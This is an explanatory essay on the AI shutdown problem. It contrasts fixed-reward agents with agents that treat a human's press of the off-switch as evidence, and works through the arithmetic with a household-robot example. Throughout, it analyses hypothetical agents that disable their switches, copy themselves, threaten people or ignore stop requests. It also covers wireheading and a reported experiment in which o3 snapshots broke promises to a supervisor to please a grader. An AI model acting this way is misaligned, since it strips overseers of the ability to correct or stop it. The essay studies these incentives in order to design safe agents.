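# Fixed Rewards, Learning from Human Choices, and an Agent's Incentive to Disable Its Off-Switch

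## The off-switch problem and two kinds of objective

The off-switch problem, which AI safety researchers also call the shutdown problem, is how to build an artificial agent that lets people turn it off even when it can stop them. An off-switch is the simplest safety device for most machines, but it may fail against an agent that pursues a goal, has information about the switch and can disable it, because an agent usually cannot reach its goal once it is off.

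*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, with an imagined robot. MuZero has no information that people can shut it down and no way to prevent them, so whether it stays on depends only on them. The robot has both the information and the means to resist, so whether it shuts down depends partly on its own preferences. It could copy itself to another server, block access to its power source, or make promises and threats. Here, as in Thornley's paper, saying that a machine "wants" or "knows" something is shorthand for how it acts.

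Such agents can treat the same off-switch very differently, depending on their objectives. One kind of agent maximises a reward that it takes as given. Another tries to serve a human whose values it has to work out from her choices, including her decision to press the switch.

### Early history of the worry

Alan Turing raised the subject in a BBC radio broadcast in May 1951. He imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that humanity should feel greatly humbled even so. In that scenario the switch works. Nine years later Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, considered the case where people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running. He wrote that they had better be quite sure its purpose is the one they really desire.

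Neither passage explains why a machine would tamper with its own switch. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an explanation in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted in 2007 and published the next year. Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is self-protection. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, is a robot whose objective counts only chess games. The robot plays no games when it is off, so every future in which someone unplugs it scores very low. Any action that makes those futures less likely therefore scores higher than leaving things alone, and the robot picks the higher score. The argument doesn't require a survival instinct or malice. Omohundro's later *Rational Agents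 Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if the roboticist keeps trying to pull the plug, killing the roboticist becomes a useful subgoal, since the chess objective includes no penalty for murder.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form. In his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its off-switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

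The chess robot is a counterexample to some people's reply that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs self-preservation into it. Thorstad (2026) raises a better objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thorstad points out that an agent won't necessarily pursue survival just because survival helps with one of its goals. It may have several goals, and one of them may be respect for human preferences, which can give it a reason not to resist. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that nearly every capable agent will resist shutdown, but it doesn't undermine the chess robot example. It also gives us a reason to examine what an agent's objective contains.

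### Terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Its policy is the rule that gives an action for each situation it may observe. A reward function is a rule, usually a computer program, that scores what the agent does or brings about. Designers can write one by hand or train a neural network to predict how a human would rate behaviour, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent or for the human, and much of the subject depends on distinguishing the two.

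The expected value of an action is the average of the values it might have, each weighted by its probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

A prior belief is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before an observation, and a posterior belief is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying each prior by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a robot starts with a 50% belief that its owner drinks coffee. Coffee drinkers leave a cup in the sink on 60% of mornings, and other people on 20%. If the robot sees a cup in the sink one morning, the products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so its posterior belief that she drinks coffee is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

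### The two objectives

A fixed-reward agent maximises a reward that it takes as given. When the human presses the button to switch it off, the agent treats this as an event in its environment, like a power cut, and infers nothing from it about what is worth doing. The chess robot and the coffee robot are both fixed-reward agents.

A choice-informed agent maximises the human's utility, is uncertain what that is, and treats her choices as evidence about it. Russell states the idea as three principles in Scientific American: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it can learn about them by observing people's choices. In one sense this objective is also fixed, since the agent never stops serving her, but its estimate of what serving her requires changes.

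Uncertainty about the reward is not enough to separate the two kinds of objective. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) cite a standard result from planning that an agent that is unsure of its reward function, and can learn nothing more about it, behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possible reward functions. Such an agent may be very uncertain and still act like the coffee robot. Uncertainty starts to matter when the agent can observe something that bears on the reward. For that reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a human turning the robot off from a bolt of lightning doing the same. A person tends to press the switch when the robot's plan is bad, whereas lightning strikes whether the plan is good or bad.

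The wider framework is the assistance game, which earlier papers call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In it, a human and an agent share a payoff that only the human knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game. In that model, every act comes with a shutdown instruction, and the agent's payoff is the satisfaction of the human's preferences. One requirement is that the human's preferences about shutdown and her other preferences be independent of each other.

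### Three meanings of "reward-maximising"

Writers on AI call an agent "reward-maximising" in at least three senses. The agent may plan with a reward function that its designer wrote, using it to score the predicted results of each action and then taking the action with the highest score. It may instead seek the reward signal itself. Or a developer may have trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned high reward more likely.

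Omohundro's chess robot illustrates the difference between pursuing a goal and pursuing the signal that measures it. The robot has an internal register that counts the games it has won. It has to play chess if its objective is to win games, but if its objective is to make the register as large as possible, it can skip chess and increase the number directly, which researchers call wireheading. The difference also affects the robot's incentive to avoid shutdown. A robot that aims to win games loses from shutdown because it can't win while it is off, whereas one that seeks the signal loses only if shutdown cuts the signal, and it would press the off-switch itself if doing so increased the signal enough.

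Training by reinforcement learning implies neither of the others. The usual argument comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), which argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was probably processing facts about rubbish and bins at the time, so those computations grow stronger, and the robot may never come to care about reward. If reward arrives exactly when the robot reaches a goal, training selects for reaching the goal as strongly as for high reward, so this selection doesn't show that the robot will pursue reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness.

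*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) takes a less settled view. In its simplified model of training, three kinds of agent can do equally well: one that seeks reward or something close to it, one that collects reward to gain influence later for some other long-term goal, and one with a mix of narrower motives that together earn the maximum reward. The developer cannot tell from the reward record which kind it has.

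Reward-seeking does appear in practice, though. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for it in snapshots that OpenAI saved during a reinforcement learning run of its o3 model without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task, and the other learned that it rewards honesty. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. In a late snapshot, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In an earlier snapshot the rates were 40% and 24%, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader over training.

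This finding makes it hard to be confident that reward will stay a minor motive, as Turner expected. But Turner explicitly did not analyse language models that go through reinforcement learning after their initial training on text, and o3 is such a model. The finding also doesn't make the second meaning follow from the third. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all, and they treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the type of task.

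"Fixed-reward agent" therefore covers the first meaning, and the second when the agent maximises the signal itself. A developer's use of reinforcement learning does not by itself place an agent in either class.

### Four behaviours around a switch

"Accepting shutdown" can also mean several things. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist them. Four narrower behaviours are part of this broad property or closely related to it, and an agent can show some of them without the others.

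The first is leaving the switch working. Soares and colleagues also ask that the agent tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report the fault.

An agent can leave its off-switch working and still ignore it when a human presses it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, imagine a chatbot whose objective is to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. When the person asks it to stop, it opens a new chat window and carries on. Carey and Everitt define obedience as shutting down with probability 1 whenever the human requests it, and they count the shutdown as complete only if any subagents the system has created also stop.

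A useful agent must also not press its off-button itself. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) consider an AI whose goal is to be shut down. Such an agent has no reason to damage the button or keep running after someone presses it, but if it had access to the button, it would press it rather than do other work.

The last is that the agent doesn't influence whether the human presses the button. The same chatbot could obey every request to stop and yet steer the conversation so that no request ever comes. It could also make itself indispensable, so that turning it off would do serious harm and even an attentive user would have no reason to ask. Thornley puts the idea in terms of probability. Suppose the human will press with probability *g* if the agent leaves the button alone. The agent is trying to prevent a press if it acts to push the probability below *g*, and trying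 to cause one if it acts to push it above *g*.

Thornley wants agents that neither prevent nor cause a press of the off-switch. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a press, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. That is plausible when the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe, but much less so when it shuts down to avoid ordinary work.

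These distinctions affect how much a formal result can show. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the robot has three moves. It can bypass the human by acting without giving her the chance to press the off-switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action, leaving the switch working and letting her decide. A press always succeeds, and the robot cannot persuade her. So the game tests the first and third of the four behaviours above and assumes the other two.

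### The standard example

Suppose a household robot could clear out a room full of old papers. With probability 0.8 the papers are rubbish, and clearing them is worth +10 to the owner. With probability 0.2 they include something she needs, and clearing them is worth −20. If the robot is off, nothing happens, which is worth 0. The expected value of clearing the room is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = +4.

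The robot knows these figures but cannot tell which case it is in. Like the robot in the off-switch game, it can bypass the owner, switch itself off or defer to her. Clearing the room is better than being off by an average of 4, but in one case out of five it is worse by 20.

The later sections start from these numbers and change one assumption at a time: whether the robot treats a press as evidence, how reliably the owner picks the better option, whether 0.8 and 0.2 are the right probabilities, and how much value is lost by asking her.

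## Why an agent with a fixed reward gains by disabling its switch

A fixed-reward agent gains by disabling its off-switch if it expects more reward from staying on than from being off and thinks somebody might press the switch, because disabling it removes the chance of getting the lower reward. Most of the disagreement is about how many agents meet these two conditions and how much we can conclude when they do.

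### Presses unrelated to the action's worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through the simplest case before they turn to their own proposal. An action has average worth *U* to the robot, and being off is worth 0. The robot treats the human as an ordinary part of its environment, so if it defers, she lets it go ahead with a fixed probability *p*, however good or bad the action is. Then

value of deferring = *p* × *U* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pU*.

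The robot could also act at once, for *U*, or switch itself off, for 0. The better of these is worth max{*U*, 0}, and deferring, worth *pU*, is never better. If *U* is positive, deferring is worth (1 − *p*)*U* less than acting. If *U* is negative, deferring risks a bad action that the robot could avoid by switching itself off. Deferring is as good as the better option only if *U* is 0 or the human is certain to make the choice the robot would have made.

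In the standard example, suppose the designer has written the owner's figures, +10 and −20, into the robot's reward, so *U* is 4. Suppose also a 20% chance that someone presses the switch for a reason unrelated to the papers, perhaps a child who likes the button. Deferring then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and bypassing the switch has an expected reward of 4. The press prevents a fifth of the useful clearances, which lowers the expected reward by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and a fifth of the harmful ones, which raises it by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The robot therefore loses 0.8 by deferring.

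This result depends on the press being independent of the action's value. If the owner knows that her passport is in the pile, her presses will mostly prevent harmful clearances, and in principle even a robot with a fixed reward could benefit from her knowledge of the facts. But people also need an off-switch for cases where the reward itself is wrong. Suppose the robot's reward counts old love letters as rubbish, and the owner presses the switch to save them. Her press stops an action that the robot scores at +10, and learning her reason would not change that score, so her press is no more useful to the robot than the child's.

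Making the robot unsure of its reward doesn't help by itself. Suppose it gives probability 0.8 to a reward function that scores the clearance at +10, and 0.2 to one that scores it at −20. Deferring is worth 10*p* under the first and −20*p* under the second, which averages to 4*p*, as before. If the scores were +100 and −380, the average would still be 80 − 76 = 4, so the robot would rank its three moves the same way, though a mistake would be nineteen times as bad. Deferring could become worthwhile only if a press changed the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a press doesn't change them in a fixed-reward agent.

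### The price of lock-out

The single room leaves out most of what the robot stands to lose. Once it is off, it also loses every later chance to earn reward. Suppose it clears one room a day, each worth 4 on average, and counts each day's reward at 96% of the previous day's. This percentage is its discount factor, written γ. Staying on is then worth

4 + 4 × 0.96 + 4 × 0.96² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.96) = 100.

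If there is a 1% chance that someone presses the switch before the robot starts, the robot's expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so disabling the switch is worth 1. If it had only one room to clear, its expected loss would be 0.04. If the 1% chance recurs every morning, the value of staying on falls from 100 to about 80, so permanently disabling the switch on the first day is worth about 20.

In general, the robot disables the switch when

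*q* × *V* > *c*,

where *q* is how much disabling lowers the probability of being switched off, *V* is how much more reward it expects from staying on than from being off, and *c* is what disabling costs it.

*V* grows quickly with patience. The same rooms are worth 400 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 8 at 0.5. Thornley proves more generally that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate its shutdown button. This is a problem for designers, because an impatient agent is poorly suited to any job that takes a long time to produce results.

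The robot could lower *q* in several ways, and the inequality doesn't determine which it will choose. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) lists removing the people who could intervene, complying with them, becoming indispensable to them and influencing them, and argues that the agent will compare the drawbacks of each. If people press the switch only when they are displeased, behaving well may be the option with the fewest drawbacks. An agent that leaves its switch alone for this reason still has an incentive to disable it, and may do so if the drawbacks change.

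### When the incentive disappears

The robot leaves the switch alone if it would lose more reward by disabling it than it would save. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such a loss out of their game and mention it as a subject for later work. In the example with a single 1% chance of a press, any loss above 1 is enough, so a locked panel or a modest penalty in the reward function might do. But *q*, the chance of a press, can change. If the owner announces that she is about to press, *q* rises close to 1 and disabling the switch becomes worth nearly 100. A penalty of 5, which is enough when a press is unlikely, then fails to deter the robot just when she wants to use the switch.

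The incentive also disappears if staying on is worth no more to the agent than being off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an optimal agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the shutdown state, where the reward is zero. This agent heads for shutdown, so it is as hard to put to use as Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking AI. Even idling must have a negative reward, because a robot that can idle for a reward of 0 can always expect at least as much reward from staying on as from being off, however low the rewards for its other options are.

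A short horizon reduces the incentive but may not remove it. The robot with one room left still gains 0.04 by disabling the switch, and will do so if that doesn't otherwise reduce its reward. It gains nothing only if it will finish before anyone could press the switch, or if it places no value on anything that happens later.

Finally, the agent has to know about the switch, and MuZero doesn't. An agent that knows about the switch may still be unable to do anything about it, in which case Clark calls the value of avoiding a press "a regret" and not an incentive. Ignorance and inability are not very secure safeguards against a capable agent, which may learn about its switch or find a way to reach it.

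### Nayebi's no-go proposition

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers an impossibility result for reward-maximising agents that see only part of their situation. The setting is a partially observable Markov decision process. In this standard model, the agent cannot observe the true state of the world, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possible states and chooses the actions with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Nayebi adds three elements to it:

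- a shutdown action, OFF, which takes the agent from any state to a null state with reward 0 forever;
- a reward-tampering action, REWIRE, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant *r̄*, more than twice the highest ordinary reward;
- a set of catastrophic states, which humans consider bad but which the reward function scores above zero.

The proposition is that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises it meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for corrigibility in every environment that contains these elements. In Nayebi's paraphrase, the agent must shut down when the switch is pressed, not prevent a press, not cause one, build only successors that also respect shutdown, and otherwise pursue its goal.

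In the proof, OFF is worth 0, so an optimal agent doesn't choose it if continuing is worth more. Rewiring is worth *r̄* / (1 − γ), more than any run of ordinary rewards, so the agent rewires whenever it can. Nayebi then adds a hidden route from the catastrophic states to a state with reward *r̄*/2, which is still higher than any ordinary reward, and concludes that an optimal agent will pass through the catastrophic states to reach it. The argument also holds under partial observation, because the agent's beliefs replace the true state at every step.

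The household robot shows that an agent loses more from being switched off once it has tampered with its reward. The robot's highest ordinary reward is 10, so let *r̄* be 21. With a discount factor of 0.96, a rewired future is worth 21 / 0.04 = 525, compared with 100 for clearing rooms. A 1% chance of a press now lowers the robot's expected discounted reward by 5.25 instead of 1.

The proposition proves less about off-switches than its name suggests, because OFF is the agent's own action and the proof includes neither a person who presses a button nor an action that stops her from pressing it. An agent that doesn't switch itself off when nobody has asked it to is behaving as required. It is resisting only if someone has asked and continuing still scores higher, which is again the condition *V* > 0.

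The tampering step is a case of wireheading, so it applies only to an agent that seeks the reward signal itself. The catastrophe step also has a problem if REWIRE is available. REWIRE gives a reward of *r̄* at every step, which is more than the *r̄*/2 available beyond the catastrophe, so the optimal agent would rewire at once and never go through the catastrophe.

Still, part of the result seems secure. An agent that maximises a signal it can overwrite will overwrite it and abandon its task, even if it is uncertain about the state of the world. Nayebi proposes replacing the single reward with five separate objectives in a strict order of priority.

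### The dispute over instrumental convergence

The arithmetic applies to an agent that expects more reward from staying on. Many writers on AI risk claim more broadly that nearly any capable agent will expect this, whatever its goal. They usually rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, including self-preservation, because these would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.

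In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that the second half of the thesis doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might fail. Something can be useful to have but not worth trying to get, which is the distinction between *qV* and *c*.

Gallow then tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Each way the world could turn out gets a random score for how well it satisfies Sia. The scores are independent, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same average. In a one-off choice between any two acts, such as disabling the switch and leaving it alone, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either.

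For choices made in sequence, Gallow does find a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, but argues that it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so, other things being equal, a Sia with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

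The roulette case does separate survival from having options, but only because the safe option ends the game. An off-switch usually works the other way round, because being off ends the game. Suppose an agent can choose among nine futures if it stays on and gets a single future if it is off, and all ten scores are independent draws from the same distribution. The "off" future has a one in ten chance of scoring highest, so the agent prefers to stay on nine times out of ten. Gallow accepts that the bias towards choices may overlap with self-preservation in particular decisions, and shutdown looks like one of them.

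Tarsney (2025) develops a similar idea into a reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries available to it, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, while a surviving agent can get roughly the same one by doing nothing and also has others. Survival therefore never makes the best available lottery worse and sometimes makes it better, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival. In many cases it will also give something up or take some risk to survive.

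Tarsney and Gallow differ over whether doing nothing while on is equivalent to being off. Tarsney assumes that it is, "with a modicum of idealization". Gallow lets Sia care about any difference between two futures, including whether she is running in them. Tarsney's assumption holds exactly for the household robot, which scores both idling and being off at 0. Tarsney also accepts that in real choices one option rarely includes everything the other offers, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, an agent that disables its switch might lose its owner's cooperation.

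Clark replies to Gallow without assuming that goals are drawn at random from a probability distribution. An agent with a settled goal that takes time to achieve is less likely to achieve it if it is shut down early. This argument is sound for agents that treat their goal as settled and see no corrective value in human oversight, and it essentially amounts to *V* being positive for them. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough for a prediction. The others in this exchange seem to agree, and nobody in it has an estimate of *qV* and *c* for a real system.

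Gallow also finds that Sia will often prefer to keep her present desires, because an agent with different desires would make choices that she now scores lower. She may therefore resist a shutdown if people plan to change her desires while she is off. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, this reason for resisting fails, but the household robot still has a reason to resist, because it loses 100 from being off whether or not anyone edits its reward.

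Other arguments that agents will avoid shutdown rely on how many reward functions favor it. As Clark reports, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available, and that many environments where someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about how it will behave. This objection fairly limits what we can conclude from the theorem, because developers don't choose reward functions at random.

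Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to apply the counting argument to trained agents. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed optimally in the situations it met during training. For a new situation, they take a reward function that favours shutdown and swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the swapped function favours staying on. If there are many such states, reward functions that favour staying on far outnumber those that favour shutdown.

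Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one, and it may generalize what it has learned about shutdown requests in the same way. This objection is reasonable, but it gives us reason to expect compliance only if training taught the agent something about such requests. Thorstad accepts that more experience with them during training might improve safety.

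Thorstad's other main criticism is that a request to shut down may change what an agent prefers. Thornley's theorems assume that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has manipulated its button. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that would rather stay on may prefer to shut down once someone asks, either because it cares about respecting the request or because the request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous.

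An agent that cares about respecting requests has, in effect, a high *c*. Whether that is enough to stop it from disabling the switch depends on how *c* compares with *qV*. An agent that treats the request as evidence no longer has a fixed reward, and Thorstad identifies treating requests this way with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The household robot makes only one of the two updates Thorstad describes. It raises its estimate of the chance of a press, which makes disabling the switch more valuable, but does not change its estimate of what the rooms are worth.

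## How a press of the button can be read as a choice

So far, the household robot learns nothing about the papers when its owner presses the switch. To learn from a press, it needs a model of when she would press, because Bayes' rule uses the probability of a press under each hypothesis about what she values. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer such a model, in general form, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat many kinds of human behaviour, including switching a robot off, as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody has listed them.

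### Options, grounding and reliability

The designer has to specify two things for each kind of human behaviour. The first is the set of options the person had. If the person is comparing two recordings of a robot, those are the options. If she is demonstrating a task, the options are all the demonstrations she could have given, and the robot has to guess what those are.

The other is a grounding function, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The model needs one because a reward function scores robot behaviour and can't score a sentence or a push on the arm. For example, the instruction "avoid the rug" maps to all the paths that stay off the rug, each equally likely.

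The person then picks better options with exponentially higher probability:

P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β × *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β × *r*(ψ(*c′*)))

The left side is the probability that she picks option *c* if her true reward function is *r*. The grounding function ψ maps *c* to a robot behaviour, ψ(*c*), and *r*(ψ(*c*)) is how good that behaviour is for her. The sum runs over every option *c′* in the set, so the probabilities add up to 1. If an option maps to several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

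The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably she picks the best option. When β is 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to pick the best option. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

Researchers call this a Boltzmann model, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decision-making. Jeon and colleagues justify it as the distribution that requires the fewest assumptions about someone whose choices fall short of the best by a given average amount. The model implies that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, which seems plausible for an off-switch but isn't guaranteed.

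### What a press maps to

With an off-switch, the human can press the button or do nothing. Jeon and colleagues map doing nothing to the path the robot was about to take, and pressing to the path it has followed so far, followed by staying still for the rest of the task. A press is then a choice between two paths that begin the same way and differ only in what happens afterwards.

A press is therefore rather narrow evidence. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the same grounding and prove that a stop constrains the reward function only through features that appear along the robot's path. If the owner stops the robot on its way to the papers, the robot learns nothing directly about the dishes. In one grid world, five stops left a wider range of reward functions possible than five demonstrations, comparisons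 or corrections did. But when the researchers sampled feedback at random in a world containing lava, agents that learned from stops did better than those that learned from comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas the two randomly chosen paths in a comparison rarely differed in whether they touched it.

Other researchers model stops differently. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume that the person sees the whole planned path and chooses when to end it, so her options are all the possible stopping times. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, treat a stop as more likely the further the robot's actions fall short of the best ones available, without defining a set of options for stops. She might therefore stop a robot that is doing something useful because it could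 be doing something much better, whereas in Jeon and colleagues' model she compares the robot's plan only with staying still.

### Bayes' rule in the standard example

In the standard example, staying still is worth 0. Since exp(0) is 1, the formula becomes

P(press | *r*) = 1 / (1 + exp(β*r*)),

where *r* is now just the worth of clearing the room, either +10 or −20. With β = 0.1, she presses with probability 1 / (1 + *e*) = 0.27 if the papers are rubbish and 1 / (1 + *e*⁻²) = 0.88 if she needs something. Multiplying by the prior beliefs gives 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.215 and 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176, so after a press the probability that clearing is bad is

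0.176 / (0.215 + 0.176) = 0.45.

The expected worth of clearing is now 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × (−20) = −3.5, so the robot has good reason to stop. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Chance of a press if clearing is good | Chance of a press if clearing is bad | Probability that clearing is bad, after a press | Expected worth of clearing, after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% | +4 |
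| 0.02 | 45% | 60% | 25% | +2.5 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 88% | 45% | −3.5 |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 100% | −20 |

With β = 0.02, the expected worth of clearing the room is still positive after she presses the switch, so the robot still favors doing it. The expected worth reaches zero when β is about 0.053. Not pressing the switch is also a choice, so it is evidence too. With β = 0.1, if she watches the robot and doesn't press, the probability that clearing is bad falls to 4% and the expected worth rises to +8.8. The off-switch game addresses whether the robot should keep the switch working to get this evidence.

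Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating β by asking people to give feedback on a task whose reward function the robot already knows. They found in simulations that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because the robot becomes too confident in people's mistakes, and they advise erring on the low side. That advice is risky for an off-switch, because a robot that assumes a low β stays close to its prior belief, which here favours acting. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying β with the expected reliability of each piece of feedback, which might let a robot give more weight to a deliberate press than to a hurried one.

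The choice of model can matter even more than β. Suppose the robot can only clear the room or idle. Under Baur and colleagues' model, the owner never stops the robot when the papers are rubbish, because clearing is then the best action available and there is no shortfall. A single press therefore proves that she needs something in the pile. The same press could leave the expected worth at +2.5 or lower it to −20, depending on how the designer models her.

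### Reading a press as a low score

A designer could instead treat a press as a score, such as by subtracting 5 from the robot's reward each time. The robot would then gain from anything that made presses less common, even if it still shredded the same papers. If the robot treats a press as a choice, a press changes its estimate of what clearing is worth, and preventing the press would not make the papers any less valuable to her. It is also unclear why the score should be −5, because her press suggests that being off is better than clearing, but she might press whether clearing is worth −1 or −20.

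Experiments on teaching suggest that even praise and scolding aren't meant as scores to be added up. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without going through the garden. The trainers rated individual steps on a scale from an electric shock to treats. For 36 of the 39, the ratings for a loop along the path and back through the garden added up to a positive total. A dog that maximised its score could therefore have circled forever without entering the house. In later experiments, reported in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) again found a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate what the learner should do.

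The same behaviour can also earn opposite scores. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to rate a virtual dog taking a mediocre route, on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step averaged +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, but −18.3 if it had already been taking the mediocre route. For this reason, Jeon and colleagues map praise to what the robot did and punishment to what the person had expected it to do. None of these participants had an off-switch, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about presses. They are still a good reason not to treat a human signal as a fixed quantity of reward.

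### Pressing instead of speaking

A press gives the robot more information if the owner could have corrected it in another way. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice".

Suppose the 20% chance that the papers matter consists of a 10% chance that she needs only a blue folder and a 10% chance that she needs the whole pile. Clearing everything is worth −20 in both cases. She could also tell the robot to leave the folder and clear the rest, which is worth −20 if she needs the whole pile and +8 otherwise. Let β be 0.1 again.

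If the robot ignores that she could have spoken, a press raises the probability of each case from 10% to about 23%. Sparing the folder then has an expected worth of +1.7, so it looks like a good next plan. If the robot includes speaking among her options, the probability that she needs only the folder rises to just 12%, because she would probably have mentioned the folder if that were all she needed. The probability that she needs the whole pile rises to 32%. Sparing the folder then has an expected worth of −1.1, so the robot should leave the pile alone.

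This calculation puts all three options in one set, whereas Jeon and colleagues use two stages. The person first chooses a kind of feedback and then a particular piece of feedback, with a separate β for each stage. They tested this with a simulated person who could either stop a robot or correct its path around lava. When every available correction led through lava, she usually pressed the switch, and a robot that considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad. It also did better in new environments than a robot that ignored them, especially when she chose reliably between the two kinds of feedback. But when she chose between them at random and the robot assumed otherwise, it formed badly wrong beliefs and performed worse.

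### Wrong assumptions about the options

The owner may have pressed the switch because she was on the phone and couldn't speak. In that case, the robot is wrong to conclude that she probably needs more than the folder, and it gives up a plan she might have liked.

The robot can also misread its owner if she didn't notice an option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she hasn't seen the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. Likewise, an owner who hasn't noticed the robot approaching her papers isn't choosing to let it continue. If the robot assumes that she is watching, it lowers its estimate of the danger from 20% to 4% because of her silence, when the estimate shouldn't change.

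Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mismatch between the options a person has and the options a robot assumes she has. The results were worst when each set contained options missing from the other and the best option was in the robot's set only. The person's choice could then be the worst option in the robot's set, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what she wanted. The researchers suggest that designers err towards assuming a large set of options.

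Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They imagine someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick and can't avoid spilling most of a cup of coffee. A robot that assumes she could have kept the cup upright concludes that she wants to spill it. They prove that if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates her options can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing.

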